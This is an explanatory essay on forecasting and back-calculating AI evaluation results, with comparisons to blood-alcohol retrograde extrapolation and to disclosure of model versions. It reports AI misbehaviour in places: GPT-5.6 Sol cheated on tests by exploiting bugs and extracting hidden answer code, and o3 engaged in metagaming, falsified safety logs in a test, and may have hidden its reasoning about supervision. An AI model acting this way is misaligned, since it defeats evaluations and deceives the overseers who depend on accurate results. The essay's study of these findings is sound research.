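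Starting a forecast from 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours delays the predicted dates by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 130 days per doubling. That is small compared with the disagreements about pace. Removing the noise would mainly lower the most recent points, because METR found that it had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. The correction would therefore barely change a trend fitted to many years of models, but it could considerably shrink an apparent acceleration that depends on the last few.

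### Three horizons for one model

By June 2026, the end of the suite had become a practical problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

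| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving these attempts out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

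The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress on a trend that doubles every 130 days. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because the judgment partly assumes the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

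### Growth curves that agree only about the past

The trend from one model to the next raises the same problem about the curve's shape. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are calculated without release dates. The exponential growth appears when forecasters plot the results. The two statisticians don't dispute that pattern, but others could fit almost as well.

Suppose that the best 50% horizon rose from 45 minutes to 12 hours in 520 days, which is four doublings at an average of 130 days each. One forecaster assumes that every doubling takes 130 days. Another assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a third that each takes 10% more. During the 520 days, the other two curves never differ from the steady one by more than about 16%, far less than the uncertainty in a single horizon. After that they separate quickly:

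| Assumption | Time until a one-month horizon (167 hours) | Time until a one-year horizon (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 2.0 years | 4.6 years |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |

Under the last assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after 2.7 years. More precise measurements of past models would help a little, but a forecaster choosing among these curves today must rely mostly on other considerations, such as expected spending on computing or the effect of AI on AI research.

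A longer record can help distinguish the curves, unless the pace of progress changed within it. Epoch AI associates the acceleration in several of its metrics with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so a smooth curve fitted to models from before and after that arrival may describe neither period well.

A forecast of a related measure, the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out a chain of thought, failed within months. The forecasters' median prediction, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), by the same forecasters, roughly estimates the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The exact figure is uncertain because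 the model comes close to the top score on their tasks, but even the bottom of the range is above the level they had forecast for 2028.

### Sudden gains with scale

Researchers had argued about abrupt changes before METR began measuring time horizons. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

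Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer is correct. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L symbols entirely right with probability p^L. For ten symbols:

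| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress in the left column looks like a sudden gain in the right one. The model in the first row would probably score zero on a 100-question test, although it was already improving. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

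This reply helps forecasters, who can extrapolate the smooth measure and then convert it into the score they want. But the jump is still real for someone who needs the whole answer to be right. The conversion also magnifies errors. A forecaster who predicts 90% accuracy per symbol when the truth is 93% will predict that the model gets 35% of ten-symbol answers right, when it gets 48%. And the formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, which is much less plausible for a week of research than for a ten-digit sum.

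Some measures also change course without any help from the scoring rule. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such cases in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is an error rate or another measure of performance, x is the model size, the amount of data or the amount of compute, and a is the level that y approaches as x grows. On a log-log plot of y − a against x, the slope changes from −c₀ to −(c₀ + c₁) around x = d, and f determines how gradual the change is. Multiplying by more factors of the same form adds more breaks.

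Although the formula can describe a break, fitting it to data from far below the break can't reveal it. If c₁ = 1 and f = 0.5, the last factor lowers the curve by only 0.005% at a scale of d/100, which no experiment would detect. At 10d it lowers the curve tenfold. Someone whose largest model was a hundredth of the size at which the break occurs would therefore get an excellent fit with no break. If f is 1, the change is more gradual and the effect at d/100 is 1%, so very precise measurements might give some warning.

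### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Developers often need shorter-range forecasts, such as how a model will perform at the end of its training. They can usually predict its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, but a low loss is only an indirect sign of ability. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia et al., 2025) therefore used two curves. The first predicts the loss on each task from the size of the model and its training data, and the second predicts accuracy from that loss. Both curves were fitted to small models that used 1% as much computing as the two large target models. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within two percentage points of the target models' actual accuracy.

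In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing results and found that performance on downstream tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts within single training runs. They collected 682 real runs, showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run and asked for its values at eight later points. These values were training losses or rewards (the scores that guide reinforcement learning), not benchmark results, so the study doesn't show whether early training predicts ability. The skill score is

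S = 1 − R

where R is the forecast's error divided by the error from simply repeating the last observed value, averaged geometrically over the runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than repeating the last value scores 0.

| Kind of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

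The language models' input also included the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code. This extra information hardly mattered for the smooth loss curves, whose early shape is mostly enough to predict the rest. For the noisy reward curves, it accounted for a third of the best language model's advantage over curve fitting. On runs from the public site Hugging Face, which often have few recorded points, every method lost most of its skill. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

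Information from outside the curve helped most when the process behind the curve was about to change. Zhao and colleagues trained a set of models in which a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of training, then asked which of two runs would end up ahead. Picking the run ahead at the 20% mark was right for 46% of the pairs, slightly worse than chance. The two strongest language models read a description of the coming change and got all 36 pairs right.

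## Calculating an earlier state from a later measurement

Evaluators sometimes have to estimate how a model behaved in the past. If a developer discovers in June that a model gives dangerous advice, it will want to know how often the model did so in March, when nobody was testing for it. The developer can only start from the June rate and assume a rule for how the rate changed in between. Forensic toxicologists have long done this kind of back-calculation, because police often measure a driver's blood alcohol an hour or more after the person was driving.

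### The blood alcohol formula

While a person drinks, alcohol usually enters the blood faster than the liver can remove it, so the level rises. It peaks at some point after the last drink and then falls. Toxicologists call the first phase absorption and the second elimination. During elimination the liver works at a nearly constant rate, which makes the calculation simple. The AAFS Standards Board's *Best Practice Recommendation for Performing Alcohol Calculations in Forensic Toxicology* (2024), a standard for American expert witnesses, gives this formula:

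earlier level = measured level + β × T

Here β is the elimination rate and T is the number of hours between the event and the test. The formula assumes the person had absorbed all the alcohol by the time of the event.

Suppose that police stop a driver who has just had several quick drinks. At that moment the driver's level is 0.04 grams per 100 ml of blood, half the usual American limit of 0.08. The level peaks at 0.085 an hour later, and the police take a sample an hour after that. An expert works back from the sample at 0.015 an hour, a common figure for the average elimination rate:

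| Time (invented figures) | True level | Level from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Test, two hours after the stop | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| One hour after the stop | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| The stop | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The formula is exactly right as far back as the peak in blood alcohol. Before the peak the level was rising, but the formula assumes it was falling, so a driver who was well under the limit can appear to have been over it.

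Using a range of rates or taking another late sample would not reveal this mistake. The Standards Board requires experts to use a range of at least 0.010 to 0.025 an hour, which puts the driver between 0.09 and 0.12. If the police took a second sample an hour after the first, it would show 0.055, and the two samples would give the correct elimination rate of 0.015, but the expert would still reach the same wrong answer.

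### How large the errors are

An error in the elimination rate alone can substantially change the estimate. al‐Lanqawi, Moreland and colleagues (1992), in *Ethanol kinetics*, gave 24 men a single dose of alcohol, measured the level in their blood plasma for nine hours, and then tried to estimate the early measurements from later ones. When they used the group's average elimination rate, the errors averaged close to zero but varied widely between individuals, more so over five hours than over three. The often-cited rate of 0.015 produced underestimates because these men eliminated alcohol about a quarter faster, while the fastest rate in the group, 0.0238, produced overestimates. Over five hours, the choice between these two rates changes the estimate by 0.044, more than half the legal limit.

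For *Performing Retrograde Extrapolation of Blood Alcohol in Driving Under the Influence*, a Las Vegas study, Rattanaprasit, Stypa and colleagues (2018) had 12 people drink hard liquor and took blood about one, two and three hours after they stopped. Two of the 12 still seemed to be absorbing alcohol at the first sample. When the researchers worked back from the second sample to the first, they overestimated one person's level, even with a range of rates from 0.010 to 0.035. When they worked back from the third sample, a single rate of 0.015 slightly overestimated two people's levels, while the range overestimated nobody's. The study is too small to show how common such errors are, but it shows that someone can still be absorbing alcohol an hour after the last drink.

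The rule also changes near the end of the curve, where elimination slows. To estimate the lowest level a driver could have had, German experts use a deliberately slow elimination rate of 0.1 per mille an hour (roughly 0.010 on the American scale). In *On the Possibility of retrograde calculation of blood alcohol concentrations below 0.15‰*, Mihan, Toennes and colleagues (2026) pooled data from 87 drinkers and found an average rate of 0.156 over the whole decline but only 0.083 below 0.15 per mille. At those low levels, the 0.1 rate is therefore too fast and can overstate the driver's minimum level. To compensate, Mihan, Toennes and colleagues propose subtracting 6 to 14 minutes from the elapsed time. They also propose making no calculation from a measurement below 0.06 per mille.

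Montgomery and Reasor, in *Retrograde extrapolation of blood alcohol data* (1992), defend back-calculation as reliable when the expert makes reasonable assumptions. They expect a fairly narrow range of answers if the event came after blood alcohol peaked, and a wider one if it came before, depending on what the expert knows about the pattern of drinking. They also warn that people's reports of how much they drank are notoriously inaccurate.

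### How courts treat an assumed phase

In *Raul Mata v. The State of Texas*, a 2001 Texas Court of Criminal Appeals case, a driver's breath test showed 0.19 just over two hours after the police stopped him. The legal limit was then 0.10. The state's expert estimated that the driver's alcohol level while driving was between 0.13 and 0.23, but he didn't know the driver's weight, what the driver had eaten, how much he had drunk or when he had stopped drinking. The expert admitted that the level could have been below 0.10 if the driver had gulped down a lot of hard liquor just before the stop.

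The court held that a single test can't show which phase a person is in. The driver had blown into the machine twice, but only two minutes apart, and the expert himself counted this as one reading. The court said that an expert with several well-spaced tests, the first of them soon after the event, may need few personal details, but an expert with one late test needs many. Here the state had one late test and no personal details, and the expert had contradicted himself about both the rate and the length of absorption. The court ruled that the trial judge should not have admitted the calculation, though it did not reject back-calculation in general.

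Other American courts have objected to experts assuming which phase a driver was in. In *People v. Floyd*, which Rattanaprasit and colleagues discuss, an Illinois court reversed a conviction because the state's expert had assumed that the driver was past the absorption phase without considering all the relevant factors. A UNC School of Government guide to North Carolina law describes a similar ruling in *State v. Babich* (2017). In North Carolina, an expert may assume that a driver was eliminating alcohol only if some facts support it, such as a bar receipt, the driver's own statements or a higher reading at the roadside. The jury then decides how much weight the estimate deserves.

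North Carolina's courts have been less strict about the rate, and in one case let an expert use an average without finding out the driver's own. This makes sense given the size of the two errors. In the invented example above, a rate that was wrong by 0.010 would have shifted the answer by 0.02, while the wrong phase shifted it by 0.06. Over longer periods the rate matters more. In *State v. Davis* (2010), a witness assumed that the smell of alcohol on a driver's breath ten hours after an accident meant a level of at least 0.02, and from that calculated 0.18 for the time of the accident. The assumed rate accounted for nearly nine tenths of that figure, and no part of it was measured. The appeal court ruled the testimony inadmissible because nothing showed that a smell corresponds to 0.02.

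### What toxicologists do when the phase is uncertain

The Standards Board considers it reasonable to assume that absorption is over if the person stopped drinking more than two hours before the event. Otherwise, the expert must address the alcohol that may not yet have reached the blood. One way is to calculate the most that these drinks could add to the level and subtract it. Three of the board's worked examples show how much difference this makes:

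| Driver | Test result | If absorption was over | Allowing for unabsorbed alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped drinking three hours before the crash | 0.068 | 0.096–0.137 | Not needed |
| Drank a shot of tequila just before the crash | 0.082 | 0.097–0.120 | 0.057–0.090 |
| No information about drinking | 0.075 | 0.095–0.125 | 0.050–0.099 (one drink) |

The first driver tested below the 0.08 limit but was probably above it when she crashed, so refusing to back-calculate would have meant ignoring good evidence. For the other two, back-calculating widens the range of possible levels to include values both above and below the limit.

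Brehmer and Moore (2017), in *Retrograde Extrapolation as a Part of Accident Reconstruction*, recommend presenting calculations both with and without the assumption that blood alcohol had already peaked. They did this for a farmer whose blood alcohol was 0.03 a little over three hours after a fatal collision. Even if he had finished absorbing alcohol by the time of the collision, the Standards Board's elimination rates would put his level then between 0.06 and about 0.105, too wide a range for a firm answer.

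An expert can also check the result by calculating forward from what the person drank. Wu and Benowitz (2025), in *Theoretical and retrograde calculation of blood alcohol*, describe a factory worker who killed another driver after drinking at work. Her employer had sent her home at 4:45 pm, and her blood alcohol level was 0.22 at 8:30 pm. Calculating back from that test gave a level of 0.26 to 0.31 at 4:45. Her detailed account of what she drank gave a range of 0.14 to 0.46, or 0.16 to 0.38 after allowing for her height and weight. The expert concluded that she had been drunk when she left work.

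This agreement is weaker support than it seems, since the forward range is so wide that many backward estimates would have fallen inside it. The backward range is also too narrow. The woman drank a strong beer at 4:00, 45 minutes before she left, but the published calculation assumes she had absorbed it by then. If none of that beer had reached her blood by 4:45, the Standards Board's correction lowers the range to about 0.18 to 0.26. That is still more than twice the limit, so the expert's conclusion holds, but a similar correction would have overturned it if her test result had been close to the limit.

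### Running the time horizon trend backwards

The same problem arises with AI models. METR measured a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. Had nobody tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released 986 days before Opus 4.5, a researcher might have estimated its horizon by running the trend backwards:

earlier horizon = later horizon × 2^(−T/D)

T is now the number of days between the two releases, and D is the doubling time. METR's three doubling times come from fits to different periods and give very different answers. The calculations below are simple arithmetic on METR's figures, not METR's own estimates.

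| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Calculated horizon for GPT-4 | Error against the measured 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | Since 2024 | 9 seconds | 24x too low |
| 130.8 days | Since 2023 | 1.7 minutes | 2x too low |
| 196.5 days | Since 2019 | 10 minutes | 2.8x too high |

METR gives an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4, and only the middle result is compatible with it, barely. That match doesn't show that back-calculation works, because GPT-4 was among the models to which METR fitted both the middle trend and the slowest one. The 88.6-day trend in the first row comes entirely from models released after GPT-4, so it gives the only true extrapolation of the three, and its error is by far the largest.

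The likely reason is that the recent pace began after GPT-4. METR's estimates for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, which show no sign of growth, although the intervals are wide enough to hide some. If horizons had stayed at 3.5 minutes until late April 2024 and then doubled every 88.6 days, they would have reached 320 minutes just as Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Other histories would also fit. Someone who knew only the recent models would have had no reason to include a flat period, just as the toxicologist with two late samples could not have seen the earlier rise.

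The error from a wrong rate also grows faster here than with blood alcohol. A wrong elimination rate adds the same error for every hour, but a wrong doubling time multiplies it. Over 986 days, the fastest and slowest trends give answers that differ by a factor of 69, compared with a factor of only 2.4 if the gap were 200 days.

### Running a failure rate backwards

Time horizons have at least risen fairly steadily over the long run. Rates of misbehaviour often don't. OpenAI's graders flagged hateful content in this many of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies in real use:

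| Model | Measured rate | Calculated from the last two models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | (starting point) |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | (starting point) |

The last column is again calculated from published figures, assuming that every release multiplied the rate by the same factor. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that factor was 39.0 / 17.8, or about 2.2, and dividing 17.8 by it gives 8.1 for GPT-5.1. The measured rate was 4.7 times as high. The calculation also implies that the rate rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, when it more than halved. A straight line would have been even further off, giving an impossible −3.4 for GPT-5.1.

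These swings are much larger than random sampling would normally produce. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three models, so the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 correspond to roughly 76 and 36 flagged replies.

Hateful content is one of the worst cases, but reversals were common. Williams and colleagues list rates across all four models for nine kinds of disallowed content. The rates for five of these changed direction at every release, and only three moved the same way throughout. Rates also varied during the life of a single model, and for the typical behaviour this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues caution, however, that OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during the same weeks. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's average rate to work out what the model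 did in a particular week either.

### Phases within a training run

Training can produce changes of this kind before release. Developers usually train a model in stages with different aims, and a behaviour that grows in one stage may shrink in the next. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines a stretch of reinforcement learning in o3's training that rewarded the model for solving hard problems and came before any safety training. At the start of this stretch, the model wrote that it was in an alignment test (a test for misconduct such as deception) in 2% of such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had already reported this rise in a September 2025 paper.

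A researcher who measured awareness at 20.6% at the end and assumed it had always been at that level would have overestimated the starting value tenfold. The result also depends on the choice of tests. In tests of ability, the share of answers in which the model said it was in an alignment test stayed at zero throughout.

The next stages included alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. In these stages, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked a broader category they call metagaming, which covers any reasoning about how someone might score or supervise the model that goes beyond what is written in the scenario.

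| Situation in the test | Metagaming late in the ability training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to falsify safety logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A coding task that no one could complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A reason to fail a quiz on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Over the same period, metagaming fell twentyfold in one test, barely changed in another and more than doubled in the third. Anyone calculating the earlier model's metagaming from the released model's would need a different rule for each test, and could find those rules only by measuring the earlier model.

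Even a measured fall can be hard to interpret. In the log test, the model's misconduct also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about supervision. In the second case, the link between the model's reasoning and what it writes changed, so comparing the two scores would not show how much its awareness had changed.

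### Measuring the old version again

A developer that has kept a snapshot of an old model can run it again, whereas a toxicologist can't return a driver's body to its state at the time of the crash. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could tell when awareness rose because they had snapshots from different points in the run.

When METR introduced its larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-measured 14 of the 33 models in its old data. Its two time-horizon estimates for GPT-4 fell from 5.4 and 8.5 minutes to 3.5 and 3.6. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a small part of them to a new harness. Without the new measurements, a researcher would have had to compare Opus 4.5's score on the new tasks with GPT-4's on the old ones. For the March version of GPT-4, that comparison gives an average doubling time of 167 days, compared with 151 days if both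 scores come from the new tasks.

METR left out the other 19 models, some because they were no longer publicly available and some because they had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The oldest, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks just before OpenAI withdrew it, but used its old harness, while it ran most of the other models in the new one.

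That difference could affect scores somewhat. When METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in the old one. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old harness and 6.0 in the new one. On the new tasks the gap was only about a minute. Someone who wants to repeat a measurement later therefore needs to keep the harness as well as the model.

For a rate of misbehaviour in real use, the evaluator also needs the conversations from the time. Williams and colleagues had these and used them to run older models again on their own past conversations. For hateful content, the simulation gave 37.9 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1, almost exactly the measured 38.0. The table compares three ways of estimating GPT-5.1's rates for the nine kinds of disallowed content:

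| Way of estimating GPT-5.1's rate | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio, from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 1.5x | 14x |
| Same rate as GPT-5.2 | 1.3x | 2.5x |
| GPT-5.1 rerun on its own conversations | 1.3x | 2.1x |

The 14x error is for extremism, where GPT-5.2's rate depends on only one or two flagged replies, so the error may be partly chance. Still, assuming a constant ratio was more accurate than assuming no change for only two of the nine kinds of content. Rerunning the old model avoided the largest errors but did no better in the typical case, and for harassment it gave a rate of 34.2 when the measured rate was 70.4. This is probably due to the same differences between the simulator and the real ChatGPT that distorted OpenAI's forecasts.

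### When the old version is gone

If the developer has deleted the old model, a score recorded at the time is the next best evidence. It helps most if it comes from the phase in question. For the invented driver, a breath test at the roadside would have shown 0.04 and made the calculation unnecessary. A test half an hour after the stop, together with the later sample, could have shown that the level had been rising, though not the exact level at the stop.

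An early score also lets researchers interpolate some scores they would otherwise have to extrapolate. A researcher who knows the horizons of both the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 can assume steady growth between them, which gives 194 minutes for GPT-5, compared with the 214 minutes METR measured. The same assumption gives about 10 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which is nearly three times the measured value and outside the measurement's interval of 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. Developers can reduce such errors by recording scores at regular points and whenever the training method changes.

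An evaluator who has no early score can calculate a range for it. In Britain, Saskőy, Taylor and colleagues (2024) propose in *Back to the future* using alcohol elimination rates from 0.008 to 0.029 an hour, which they say would cover 99.7% of cases. They also want toxicologists to stop emphasising a most likely rate. They would allow back-calculation only from two hours after the last drink, because the alcohol level may still be rising before then and no range of elimination rates accounts for a rise.

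A range for an AI model is harder to justify, because nobody has measured how doubling times or ratios vary across hundreds of comparable cases. METR's three doubling times give a range of 9 seconds to 10 minutes for GPT-4, which is too wide for most purposes. It contains the true value only because one of the trends starts before GPT-4. For hateful content, two measurements don't provide a range. A cautious analyst could assume that the rate changed by up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction, which gives 8.1 to 39.0 for GPT-5.1. The measured 38.0 is just inside that range, but the largest change among the four models was a factor of 3.3, so the same approach could easily have failed.

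Sometimes it is better not to calculate an earlier level. The Standards Board forbids back-calculation from alcohol levels below 0.020, and some British toxicologists refuse to do it in other circumstances. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Alcohol Back Calculation* says such a refusal is likely to be disclosable, so a court may learn that one expert declined even if another was willing.

Many American states have avoided the problem by changing what the prosecution must prove. According to the Texas court, their laws presume that a driver was over the limit if a test taken within a reasonable time was over it, and the driver can then try to show otherwise. A company or regulator could likewise base a rule on a particular version's measured score on a particular date, instead of on when a model first crossed a threshold. Such a rule would not help a developer that needs to know how many users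 received dangerous advice in March. If the developer has kept neither the March model nor any conversations from that month, and training or settings have changed since, it can report the June rate but has no sound basis for a March figure.

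## Whether the tested version is the version in use

Even a developer that has kept all its old models may be serving a model that differs from the one it tested. The product name usually stays the same, so people can easily apply the tested model's score to a system nobody has evaluated.

### How the tested and served systems come to differ

Outside evaluators often get access before a model is finished. METR, for example, received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the final one. Developers may also continue training a model after the tests, or after its release, and serve the newer version under the old name.

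A company can make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means storing its parameters at lower numerical precision. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes almost every parameter slightly, and only testing the quantized model can show how much its answers change.

Other changes don't alter the model's parameters. The company can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), adjust the classifiers that block harmful requests and replies, connect new tools, or send some questions to a different model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) reports the effect of one such change to a tool that suggests code as programmers type. With the same model snapshot, a setting that stopped ignored suggestions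 from reappearing cut the number of suggestions each user dismissed by 22%.

### What nine providers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examine changes that materially affect what users experience but the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about what outsiders can find out. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

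| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives model versions distinct names or dates | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a version name that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 (partly) |
| Lets outsiders match the served version to an evaluation | 0 |

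None of the nine gives outsiders a way to fully check that the version served is the version evaluated. An API reply may include a version name, but users have to trust the provider that the name is accurate. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A customer who tested the model at the start and kept the same name in their software would have ended up using a very different model.

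One person assigned all the scores, although a co-author then checked the evidence behind them. The scorecard also covers only public information, so a zero means that nobody outside the company can confirm that it serves the version it tested. It doesn't show that the company serves a different one.

### What system cards say about the snapshot

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking", a name for a line of models that OpenAI can update. OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that identifies the snapshot tested. OpenAI did not repeat the safety tests for GPT-5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computing per question, because it considered the existing results strong proxies. OpenAI at least stated this assumption, so readers can question it. Later cards use similar names, such as "gpt-5.4-thinking"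 and "gpt-5.5-instant".

Anthropic comes closest to naming the exact version it tested. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its full model names has referred to one fixed snapshot, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the card's results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate how dangerous the model could be, but readers can't tell from it what the released model scored.

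### What would supply the link

Abraham and Bucknall found the best existing solution at Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models. Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if even one bit of them changes. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and later check that the served version has the same one. To fully link the tested version to the one in use, the developer would have to publish the hash with its safety results and return it with every reply. The hash would also have to cover the system prompt and the classifiers, since a change to either can alter behaviour while the model's parameters stay the same.

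A hash gives less assurance for a closed model, because outsiders can't download the files and compute the hash themselves, as they can for an open model. They would have to trust the hash the company reports or rely on an auditor with access to its servers. Even so, a hash is specific enough that an auditor or employee could show it was false, which they couldn't do with a name as vague as "gpt-5-thinking".

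Companies that host the same open model can also run it differently. Together AI says it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses. Six of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined do not publish this information, but Together AI's practice shows that disclosing it is feasible.

### Two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview

The missing link matters most if snapshots of the same model behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The first snapshot finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A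 newer snapshot finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Suppose the two snapshots are equally good. The 9 successes then fall at random among the 20 attempts, and the probability that the first snapshot gets exactly k of them is

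P(k) = C(10, k) · C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 3 this is 120 × 210 / 167,960, or 15.0%. The probability of three or fewer is 18.5%. A result at least as lopsided in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. Ten attempts with each snapshot therefore can't separate an effect of the version from chance. If the success rate really rose from 30% to 60%, AISI would need nearly 50 attempts with each snapshot for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 0.05 threshold.

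Other results make it more likely that the two snapshots really differ. The newer snapshot finished AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first snapshot never finished it. If the first snapshot also had ten attempts, an exact test that combines the two attacks gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and finds that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger than an early internal version.

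This led some commentators to argue, mistakenly, that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was nearly true of the early version, but it puts the April version about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead. Some of the benchmarks were also too easy to show the difference. AISI concluded that testing a later snapshot of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. The evidence as a whole supports this, though the rise from three successes to six would not have been enough by itself.

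### Choosing the best snapshot from a training run

Developers often choose which snapshot to release by comparing test scores, which adds another source of error. For GitHub Copilot, Microsoft scored snapshots on 19 cases based on failures it had already seen. It started with one snapshot per 100 training steps, then tested more snapshots near the promising ones. In the two training runs that produced the released models, every snapshot passed at least 14 cases, and the released snapshots had the highest scores.

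Much of this variation could be noise. Suppose that 20 snapshots are equally good and that each has a 90% chance of passing each case, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 95%, and the chance that at least one passes 14 or fewer cases is about 51%. But Microsoft found a series of consecutive snapshots that scored 18 or more in every run, which suggests that some of the differences were real.

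Even so, the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the chosen snapshot is, because the choice favours snapshots that scored well by luck. Testing the chosen snapshot again on new cases corrects for this. Microsoft tested its promising snapshots on four larger benchmarks, had staff try them, and then compared them with the existing system in experiments on real users. A developer that chose a snapshot for its low rate of misbehaviour and published that same rate as its safety result would probably make the model look safer than it is.

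### Compressed models in another language

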